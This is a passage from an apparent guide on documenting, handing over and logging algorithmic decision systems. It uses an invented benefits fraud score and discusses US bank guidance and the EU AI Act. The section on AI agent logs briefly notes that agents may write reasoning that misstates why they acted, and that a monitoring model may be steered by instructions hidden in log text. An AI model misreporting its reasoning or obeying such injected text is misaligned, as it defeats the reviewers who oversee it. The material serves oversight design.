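A successor could rebuild the model by following instructions, or by having an AI agent follow them, without understanding it. Naur's second compiler team had the documentation and still proposed changes that would have ruined the design. The successor should therefore make one real change to a copy of the model. At the invented office, a good choice is to change how the analyst's code handles a blank "months at current address" box, which it currently reads as 0. Before running anything, the successor predicts in writing whose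 scores will rise or fall and roughly how many flags will change, then runs the old and new versions side by side to check the prediction. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended comparing both versions with actual outcomes, and doing more work if the new one was no better.

The successor then defends the change to somebody who can refuse it. The regulators called this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Besides competence and influence, these people need an incentive to find fault, so it helps if they did not build the model and are paid for the quality of their criticism. The regulators had doubts about relying on a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, fraud staff with a target to meet would probably not object to a change that gave them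 more cases.

A small office with no suitable challenger could borrow a statistician from another department for a day or two. The departing analyst should also attend and ask questions, because nobody else is as likely to notice that the change ignores something the code already does. The analyst should not give the verdict, though. The regulators considered a developer an important source of information about a model's quality, but not an objective one. The exercise takes perhaps another week, and shows whether the successor can run the model and also predict and justify its behaviour.

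If the successor passes, the office can release the builder. By then it may have paid two people for one job for a month or two, and managers will be tempted to save money by shortening the overlap. Often the overlap will have to be short because the builder has given four weeks' notice. In that case the office should start with whatever depends on the builder's memory, and begin the rebuild before the notes are complete. If the successor fails and the builder leaves anyway, the owner can restrict how the score is used, replace the score with something simpler, or stop using it.

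### The American bank guidance of 2011 and 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", as well as its limitations and key assumptions. This comes close to defining a good handover, because the test is whether a stranger can understand the model. That test is easier to pass than one that requires the stranger to rebuild the model, since a reader may feel they have understood a document that leaves out a filter. The regulators based the guidance on supervisory and industry experience and cited no measurements. Banks have used it for 15 years, which shows that they can work with such a standard, but not how many failures it prevented.

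In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

| | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and influence |
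| Inventory | Banks should maintain one, with suggested contents | "Common industry practice" |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for doing so. Under a footnote, regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks still have to work out suitable controls for them.

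The regulators said that the revision reflected experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling, and that each bank's practices should fit its own risks. The OCC (2026) also presented the revision as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and many people found it too prescriptive but unclear in important places. The complaint about burden has some merit, because a bank that writes full documentation for a trivial model has less time for a dangerous one.

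American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance did not suit large language models, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Under that guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents pass work to one another, mistakes can spread between them, and a bank may be unable to say who is responsible. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), partly addressed this problem by saying that controls on AI should match the risk of the task, whether or not the AI counted as a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, rescinded that handbook too.

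In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI (OCC, 2026). It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and covers documentation, testing and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank's inventory "may" link each system to its owner, its origins and plans for keeping the work going. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, so it answers only part of the objection. Some politicians want stricter supervision. State attorneys general are asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

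For handovers, losing the sentence about unfamiliar readers seems more serious than excluding new kinds of AI. If developers undervalue documentation, as the regulators observed in 2011, they will probably write too little of it under a voluntary standard, and their successors will have too little to work from. A bank can still keep the older standard, and a benefits office, which neither document covers, can adopt it too.

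### Models bought from a supplier

An organisation that buys a model may never receive the code or training data its engineers would need to rebuild it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to apply the same principles to such models. They expected a bank to obtain evidence of how the supplier had designed and tested the product and where it might fail, and then to check the model against the bank's own results. Without the code, the bank would have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs slightly and watching the output) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another model or source of data).

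If the invented office had bought its fraud score, it could build a simple model from its own past cases as a benchmark. When the score and the benchmark disagree about an applicant, either may be wrong, since both are predictions. But if disagreements double in a month when neither the office nor its applicants have changed, the supplier has probably altered something. The office could check this more directly by submitting the same 500 made-up applications every month and checking whether any scores change.

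The regulators also wanted banks to have "as much knowledge in-house as possible", in case the contract ended or the supplier went out of business. They thought smaller banks might manage without a team of modellers, as long as they chose models and variables that suited their business. But someone on the staff has to know why the organisation chose its settings, what data it sends to the supplier, and how its staff use the results.

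A bank also needed a plan for losing access to the supplier's model. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* suggests that a spreadsheet may be enough to replace a simple application. For complex models that a bank could not quickly replicate, it recommends a challenger model, an alternative that can serve as both benchmark and backup. The office should test its backup as it would test a rebuild, by comparing the flags, and should try working without the supplier for a few days.

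SR 26-2 still recommends that banks understand and monitor the models they buy, but it does not cover in-house knowledge or plans for a supplier's exit. The regulators have proposed separate guidance on suppliers. It was not yet final in November, when the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for public comment.

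Much of this depends on the contract, which should require the supplier to give warning before it changes the model and to return the organisation's past inputs and scores in a usable form when the contract ends. The supplier might also agree to deposit the code with a third party, who would release it if the supplier went bankrupt. The organisation has the best chance of getting these terms before it signs.

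## Writing documentation that a stranger can use

The engineer who takes over a model can still question the person who built it for a while after the handover, but auditors, judges and later engineers usually have to rely on what people wrote down. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several standard documents for these readers. Some describe only the data or the model, while others describe a whole product or all the algorithmic systems a public body runs.

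### The main forms

A datasheet describes a dataset, not the models trained on it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format as a list of questions: why the data was collected, what one record represents, how the data was gathered and cleaned, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The people who assembled the data answer these questions for anyone considering training a model on it. At the invented benefits office, the successor would have learned from a datasheet for the case system about the mislabelled withdrawn applications that threw off the first rebuild.

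A model card describes one trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when developers mostly compared models by their overall performance on a test set. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists the card's nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses (results for each group and combination of groups), ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The model's developers write the card, mostly for other developers deciding whether to use the model.

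A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. AI companies publish system cards for their most capable systems, and customers, researchers and regulators read them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models in late 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 reported tests by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 also covered the model's attempts to cheat on tasks and its welfare. Mamirov and colleagues complain that many system cards are too general to act on.

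An AI bill of materials is an inventory that software can read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes it as an extension of the parts lists that companies already keep for ordinary software. It has fixed fields for the model's name, version, licence, training datasets and links to its code. A tool can generate the file from what the publisher has posted online. An organisation with such files can search them to find which of its models used a particular dataset, for example if that dataset turns out to contain stolen records.

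The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the organisation that developed it, to compile a technical file before anyone uses the system, and to keep the file up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, training data, test results, human oversight arrangements, known risks, and changes over the system's lifetime. Regulators can demand the file, but the provider does not have to publish it.

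The duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The law firm DLA Piper lists access to essential services among the stand-alone areas, and a benefits score would most likely fall under it.

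However, the Act might not cover the hypothetical fraud score. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that the European Commission's guidelines name linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. If the score is a simple weighted sum, the office may not have to produce a technical file, even though a wrong flag would harm the applicant just as much.

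Algorithm registers are public websites on which authorities list the systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and Britain made its standard record mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Officials write the entries, in theory for citizens. Peljto and colleagues cite a count of 34 registers in the EU. They also point out that neither the Dutch national standard nor the one shared by a group of European cities has a field for attaching a model card, so technical readers who want more than the summary can't find it in the register.

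### A card for the fraud score

A short model card for the invented fraud score might look like this.

| Section | Entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, trained on the office's own past applications. The head of fraud checks owns it and can switch it off. |
| Intended use | Staff use the score to choose which new applications to check by hand. They may not refuse an application because of its score. Debt collectors may not use it, because nobody has tested it on debts. |
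| Factors | Group (A or B), and whether the applicant left "months at current address" blank. |
| Metrics | Share of applications flagged, and share of flags that a check confirms. The cut-off produces about 40 flags a week, as many as staff can check. |
| Evaluation data | Last year's 20,000 applications, half from each group. |
| Training data | Earlier applications with the results of staff checks. Leaves out applications withdrawn before a check, which the case system marks "no fraud found". |
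| Quantitative analyses | Flags 12% of group A (1,200) and 9% of group B (900). The share of flags that checks confirm in each group is unknown. The owner will report it before the next retraining. |
| Ethical considerations | Flagged applicants wait longer for a decision, so group A bears more of the delay. Nobody has established why it gets more flags. |
| Caveats and recommendations | The model reads a blank "months at current address" as 0 and takes off 2 points for each month. Someone who has lived there for 30 months and leaves the box blank scores 60 points too high. Staff should get the missing answer and score the application again before starting a check. |

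The entry in the card rules out using the fraud score to collect debts and gives the reason, so a later manager who wants to extend the score to debts knows what testing to order first. A vaguer statement of intended use, such as "supports fraud prevention", would be true but would also let debt collectors claim that the model was intended for chasing people by fraud score.

The caveat is useful if it identifies the affected applicants, gives the size and direction of the error, and tells staff what to do. A successor can also test it by scoring one application twice, with the box blank and with the box filled in. Staff could do nothing with a vaguer caveat, such as "the score may be less accurate for some applicants", and nobody could prove it wrong.

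Bhat and colleagues found the same contrast in real cards. One described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" without specifying whether it suited news, social media or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people in images, gives the required image size and warns that the model may perform poorly when targets are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden, or poorly lit. Someone planning to count people in a dim car park can see from the card that PeopleNet is a bad choice.

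The card for the fraud score also lists the share of correct flags as unknown and names the person who has to find it out. Some researchers want registers to require this, so that an authority has to explain why it left a field empty.

### How complete published documentation is

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that calls every model's description page a "model card". Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and various companies for 22 kinds of information. Eighteen of these appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents described situations in which people should not use the model, and only 35% discussed bias or ethics. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the information as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards, so the label alone seems to have changed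 little.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,000 model cards, then the largest of its kind. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies that found the sections on bias, risks and limitations were often underdeveloped.

The largest recent measurement, by Erfan and colleagues, covers three times as many models. They used an open-source tool to generate a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. Licences appeared in 73% of the bills and training datasets in 39%, but technical limitations appeared in only 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. Limitations were listed for 49% of models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

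These figures may be too low. The same bills list no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, though some of the cards must state one. Bhat and colleagues found intended uses in more than half of their documents, and Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found them in all 48 of the long, popular cards they examined. The tool probably missed intended uses that were in the cards, and it may have missed some limitations too. Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

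Other counts of safety information come out far higher.

| | Sample | Method | Share with safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Tool that fills fixed fields | 9.76% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 Hugging Face cards | Rating of each card's text | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | Search for safety-related keywords | 75.2% |

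The difference in methods probably matters more than the difference in samples. A keyword search counts any mention of a risk, however brief, and Mamirov and colleagues note that many of the cards they counted dealt with safety superficially. Documentation for most widely used models now seems to mention safety, but few publishers present this information in a form that software can find or a reader can check.

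Even careful authors leave things out. Toma and colleagues chose 48 cards with at least 1,000 words of description, yet 45 had nothing on decision thresholds and 44 had no results for combinations of groups. Some models have no threshold to report, but a fraud score's threshold determines who gets investigated. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or test results, but most neglected explainability, fairness and the user's autonomy.

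The companies that build the largest models disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on a 100-point scale. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result came from memorization.

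Part of the fall reflects a stricter test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team raised the standard for several indicators. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the amount of computing power it used for training in 2024 and withheld it in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

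Mamirov and colleagues give xAI about 80%, while the Stanford index gives it 14 out of 100, because the two schemes reward different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks. The Stanford index has 34 indicators for the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and a company can publish many safety tests while revealing almost nothing about those resources. The Stanford index also seems more reliable. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to judge search engine results, and their paper describes 23 subsections but has 36 in its scoring table.

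Public registers have similar gaps. Peljto and colleagues checked Germany's two main listings, both voluntary, against a published proposal for a national register. The federal administration's listing has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the team analysed. The other contained 1,305 projects but no risk classifications. In the Netherlands, an earlier study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. The first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, which are probably the systems citizens most need to know about.

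### Why documentation fails

The people who know a model best gain the least from documenting it, as American bank regulators noted in 2011. They can already use the model, and writing takes time from their next project. A company may also fear that documentation will reveal its methods to competitors.

The Stanford index offers some support for this explanation. Its three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. A business customer can insist on documentation before signing a contract, but someone who downloads a free model has no such leverage. That may be why Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation. But four companies are a small sample, and IBM's score of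 95 has a large effect on their average.

Documentation also stops matching a system as the system changes. Toma and colleagues found a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, whose settings file specifies 128 frequency channels. The research paper linked to it gives 80, because OpenAI wrote the paper for earlier versions. A reader who relies on the paper for the newer version will prepare the sound files wrongly.

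The invented office could have this problem as soon as it improves its score. If it changes how it handles blank addresses, the caveat about 60 points becomes false the same day, and staff who follow it will waste time correcting an error that no longer exists. The office could avoid this by giving the card and the model the same version number and refusing to release one without the other. It could also have the test program write the figures into the card, so nobody has to remember to update them.

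A completed field can also contain nothing useful. Nearly all the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. The tool may again be partly responsible, but people write uninformative entries too. Chae and colleagues object to warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that give no test procedure or conditions under which the harm occurs. Bhat and colleagues quote a company that says it tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but doesn't say which data or whether it checked the results.

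Completeness scores can make this worse, because an author can raise the score by typing anything into a blank field. A good entry can also be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in about 100 documents, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

### Prompts, automatic drafts and legal duties

One proposal is to prompt data scientists to document a model while they are still building it. Bhat and colleagues made DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links each section to the relevant code, and points out empty sections before the card is exported. Sixteen people then worked on an incomplete card containing three statements that contradicted the code, eight with the add-on and eight without it.

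Three of the eight people with the DocML add-on wrote something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group 10% of the time (56 of 560 possible combinations). DocML did not help people find mistakes. The group using it corrected 9 of its 24 contradictory statements, and the other group corrected 10. DocML did make it easier to find the relevant code and to keep the card and the notebook consistent. Everyone in the experiment had just been told about model cards, so the results can't show whether someone who normally writes no documentation would start because of DocML.

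A language model could do the writing. Toma and colleagues used one to draft cards for their 48 models from the developers' published files. A jury of other language models rated 26 of the drafts entirely correct and found a single faulty section in most of the rest. No person checked the jury's ratings, so the true figure could be higher or lower. About 60% of the errors were statements that did not match the cited file, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% had no support in the files.

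Newer language models will probably copy figures more accurately, but they cannot include information that nobody recorded. The caveats section was empty in 12 of the 48 AI-drafted cards, compared with three of the human-written ones. The language model also relied heavily on research papers about each model, which don't exist for a benefits office's fraud score. The office could reasonably let AI draft the sections on data and test results, and have the departing analyst write the caveats.

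Toma and colleagues also had a language model rearrange existing cards under standard headings, which is safer and would help with the 947 section names. The typical card lost 4.5% of its facts. About 10% of the subsections needed corrections because the language model had added or misread something, mostly about intended users and ethics, so a person still has to check those parts.

Legal duties address the incentive problem most directly, because a company will have to produce the technical file to sell a high-risk system in the EU. That duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows how good the files will be. The evidence from weaker measures is not very encouraging. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored only slightly higher than the others, and the more open companies may have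 been readier to sign. An authority can also carry out a legally required data protection impact assessment yet leave the field for it blank in a public register.

The Dutch register did help the officials who filled it in. Nieuwenhuizen, whose study Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that registering a system made officials consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Oversight bodies and campaign groups, which might have benefited most from the entries, said they were of limited use.

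Even when a law requires an entry, somebody has to read it and send it back if it is useless. The invented office can arrange this without a law. Before each new version goes live, the head of fraud checks gives the card to a colleague from another department and asks whether the debt collectors may use the score, what happens if an applicant leaves the address box blank, and who can switch the model off. If the colleague cannot answer from the card alone, the author rewrites the entry before the new version goes live.

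## Recording decisions so that they can be reviewed

A model card describes how a model treats applications in general, but when one applicant complains, a reviewer needs to know what happened to that application. The office therefore needs a log, which is an automatic, time-ordered record of what the system received, produced and did. The log is good enough if someone who was not involved can use it to reconstruct a contested decision months later.

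The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a 2026 draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, applies a similar test. For the purposes of the EU's AI Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction is meant to let the provider or a public authority verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could be enough for both checks and still not explain why an office refused somebody's claim, because the refusal also depends on what the staff did.

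### What the log has to contain

For the invented benefits office, each application would need the following entries.

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The input as received, including blanks | Staff may later correct the case file, which hides what the model received |
| The versions of the model, its code and its training data | The reviewer has to rerun the same model, not its successor |
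| The score and the threshold | The office may have moved the threshold since |
| What the caseworker saw | A bare flag may influence a person differently from a score or a list of reasons |
| What the caseworker did and why, including any override of the score | The refusal may owe more to the person than to the model |
| The outcome, including any check or appeal | Without it nobody can say whether the flag was right |
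| The time of each step, and a case number on every entry | The reviewer has to put the steps in order |

A version number is only useful if it leads to the exact files. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, recommends giving a unique identifier to each dataset and to each run of the process that produces a model, so that an engineer can trace a model back to its data.

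Logged times can mislead if computers' clocks disagree. If the clock on the computer that calculates scores runs five minutes fast, a score produced at 10:00 is logged as 10:05, and a caseworker who refuses the application at 10:03 appears to have decided before seeing the score. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard for AI logs, calls for developers to justify the accuracy of their timestamps and for log entries to follow the order of events where feasible.

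Software can record most of this automatically, but not a person's reasons, so the 2025 draft also counts notes and overrides that staff enter by hand as log entries. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams rely on an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead a named reviewer with authority to decide, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

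### One complaint with two different logs

In the invented example, the refused applicant's complaint reaches a reviewer in October, after the analyst has left. The log contains these entries.

| Time | Entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:12 | Application arrives with "months at current address" blank |
| 3 March, 09:13 | Model version 1 reads the blank as 0 and gives a score of 640. The threshold is 600, so it flags the application |
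| 5 March, 14:20 | Caseworker opens the case and sees the flag and the score, without reasons |
| 5 March, 14:31 | Caseworker asks for bank statements |
| 14 March, 11:05 | Statements arrive |
| 20 March, 16:40 | Caseworker refuses the application. Reason: "high score, statements inconclusive" |

The reviewer runs version 1 on the stored input and gets 640, which matches the score in the log. The applicant says that they had lived at the address for 30 months. When the reviewer enters 30, the score drops by 60 points to 580, which is below the threshold, so the blank caused the flag. According to the model card, staff were supposed to get the missing answer and score the application again before starting a check, but the log contains no second score.

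The card also forbids staff to refuse an application because of its score, yet the caseworker gave the score as a reason. The reviewer cannot tell from the log how much the score mattered, since the caseworker might have refused the application on the statements alone. But the log contains enough information for the reviewer to send the application back for a new decision without the score, and to give the applicant a specific explanation.

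Now suppose the log is the same except that it does not record the model version. The reviewer discovers that in March the analyst was also testing a second version on some live applications. This trial version ignored the address question and gave more weight to other answers. Both versions return 640 for this applicant, so the reviewer cannot tell from the score which one the office used.

Filling in the blank would have prevented the flag under version 1 but changed nothing under the trial version. The reviewer can no longer tell why the model flagged this person, or whether the caseworker's failure to ask for the missing answer did any harm. The office also can't tell which other applicants with a blank box got 60 points too many, because it doesn't know which version scored them.

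The applicant can still get a new decision, because the caseworker's stated reason is in the log. The missing version mostly makes it harder for the office to find and correct the same mistake elsewhere. It would be worse if the analyst had overwritten version 1 and kept only the trial, because the reviewer would rerun the application, get 640, and wrongly conclude that the blank had made no difference.

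To find such gaps before anyone complains, an office can pick a closed case every month and ask a colleague who had no part in it to reconstruct the decision.

### Logs of AI agents

If the invented office used an AI agent to process applications, the agent might look up an employer in a database, write to the applicant, and pass a summary to a second agent that drafts the decision. The log would need to include the agent's instructions, every use of a tool and its result, any reasoning the agent wrote out, and the messages between agents. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft already lists other AI systems as a source of log data, for example when one system hands a decision to another.

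A reviewer can rerun a fraud score but usually cannot rerun an agent and expect the same result. A language model's output is normally partly random, the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and the databases will have changed. The log therefore has to keep the replies the agent received as well as its queries. If the applicant's employer was wrongly missing from the employer database in March and someone has since added it, a reviewer who had only the query would think the agent had overlooked the entry.

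An agent's written reasoning can give a reviewer useful leads, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible account that does not match what determined its action. The reviewer can at least compare the reasoning with the logged actions. If the agent wrote that it had read the bank statements, but the log has no entry for opening them, the agent did not read them.

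Messages between agents matter because a mistake can occur at the handover. The first agent might shorten "the employer has not replied yet" to "income unverified", and the second might refuse the application on that basis. The second agent's log would look reasonable by itself. Only someone who can match the two logs by case number will find the mistake.

All this produces more text than an office can read. If each of the 20,000 applications leaves 200 entries, that makes 4 million entries a year. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 11,100 hours to read them, or roughly seven years of full-time work. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an organisation may give a reviewer too many records deliberately, or because it never considered what the reviewer needed.

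Another AI model could read the logs and pass suspicious cases to people. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 cases contain a serious mistake, and the model catches 90% of these and wrongly reports 2% of the sound cases.

| | Reported to people | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistake | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No serious mistake | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| Total | 576 | 19,424 | 20,000 |

People now have to read 576 cases instead of 20,000, a large saving even though more than two-thirds of the reports are false alarms. The 20 missed cases are harder to deal with, because staff who check a random 300 of the unreported cases have about a 73% chance of finding none of the 20, and may then conclude that the reading model misses nothing.

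They would learn more by slipping in 100 cases with known mistakes and counting how many the model reports. But that measures only how well the model catches the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. If the reading model is the same as the agent, or closely related to it, it may also misread a payslip in the same way the agent did. And the log contains text from applicants and the agent, some of which the reading model might take as an instruction to pass the case.

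If the log has fixed fields, an ordinary database query can answer some questions without a model. For example, it can list every refusal for which no caseworker opened the file. It makes sense to answer as many questions as possible this way, and to use a model for the remaining free text.

### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for a system that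 produces benefits scores, so its provider has to work out what to log from the general purposes.

*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, and adds that the period must suit the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. In the invented case, an office that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted the 3 March entries a month before the reviewer started. Six months seems too short for any decision that people can appeal.

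Deployers will also have to tell people when a system in one of the Act's stand-alone high-risk areas helps to make decisions about them. Otherwise, few applicants would know there was a log to ask about.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on the same dates as the duty to compile a technical file, which is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, gives older systems more time. A system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the invented fraud score counts as high-risk AI at all, the office could therefore run it unchanged for more than three years without an AI Act log.

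One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft standard on logging supplies the technical specification and the European draft connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final in early June 2026, and publication is planned for mid-2027. Once the EU has officially cited such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

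Both drafts leave much of the choice to the provider. Under the 2025 draft, risk determines which events a system logs, and the provider has to explain and justify its criteria, its privacy limits, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. A reviewer can at least challenge that justification. The draft also states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Where harm is irreversible, CEN-CENELEC's European draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which is stricter than the Act's six months.

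### How records change the work

People may work differently when they know that a system records their work. In the 1990s Philip Agre used the word "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) apply his idea to the records that organisations keep to answer for their algorithmic systems. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use such systems, recruiting them through the online platform Prolific. Most had no more than five years' experience.

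The records mostly served the organisations that kept them. Of the respondents, 74% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve the system's performance, 65% to verify that it worked or to find faults, and 47% to monitor or improve the performance of staff. Only 31% mentioned legal compliance. While 41% said their organisation recorded information about users, 9% said it recorded information about other people affected by the results. This last group includes people assessed by a fraud score, and a log designed for finding bugs may contain nothing that explains to them why they were refused.

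Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One had seen people make "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets and reverse them after the audit, which is one reason to protect logs against alteration. One mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and others said colleagues had become less active or depressed.

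The survey is good evidence that resistance occurs, but it does not reliably measure how common it is, because respondents came from a single platform and were describing their colleagues. The systems covered ranged from hiring to logistics, and the records included customer data and financial details, so many answers may have little to do with logs of individual decisions.

Caseworkers in the invented office will probably adapt to the log. If they have to give a reason only when they override the score, agreeing with it saves them work and leaves nothing for a manager to criticise. They would then override the score less often, even if it got no better. The office can avoid this by asking for a short reason whether caseworkers accept or override the score, and by promising not to use the log in staff appraisals. Chappidi and colleagues also suggest limits on using such records to monitor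 workers.

### What to leave out

A small model's logs need little storage. If each application at the invented office takes up 10 kilobytes, a year's worth comes to 200 megabytes. Storage is a real problem for larger systems. Chappidi and colleagues cite research on mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. The 2025 draft notes that logging can also slow a system down. Logging software can be a security risk too. In 2021, a flaw in log4j, a widely used logging tool, endangered the many systems that depended on it.

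Privacy is a better reason to record less. The office's log would hold the incomes and addresses of 20,000 people a year, including 17,900 whom the score does not flag. European data protection law requires an organisation to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, use it only for that purpose, and delete it afterwards. Organisations may be tempted to record everything first and narrow it down later. Only 18% of the survey's respondents considered the reuse of recorded data a concern.

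Deleting the records of everyone whom the score did not flag would make it harder to assess whether the score is fair, even though it would seem to protect the most people. Chappidi and colleagues recall a British police force's face recognition system whose fairness was harder to assess because it deleted the images of people it did not recognise. If the benefits office kept only the flagged applications, it could not calculate that the score flags 12% of group A and 9% of group B.

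The office can leave caseworkers' keystrokes and screen recordings out of the log, since a note of which information the screen displayed is enough. It also doesn't need to copy bank statements into the log, as long as the log identifies the exact document in the case file. It can use a case number instead of the applicant's name, and after a few weeks it can delete technical messages that only help engineers find bugs.

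The office should keep the full entry for as long as the applicant can appeal, plus the time a review takes. After that, it can delete the applicant's answers and the case number, and keep the group, model version, score, threshold and outcome, which it needs to compare the two groups from year to year.

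## Planning an audit: the question, the standard and the access

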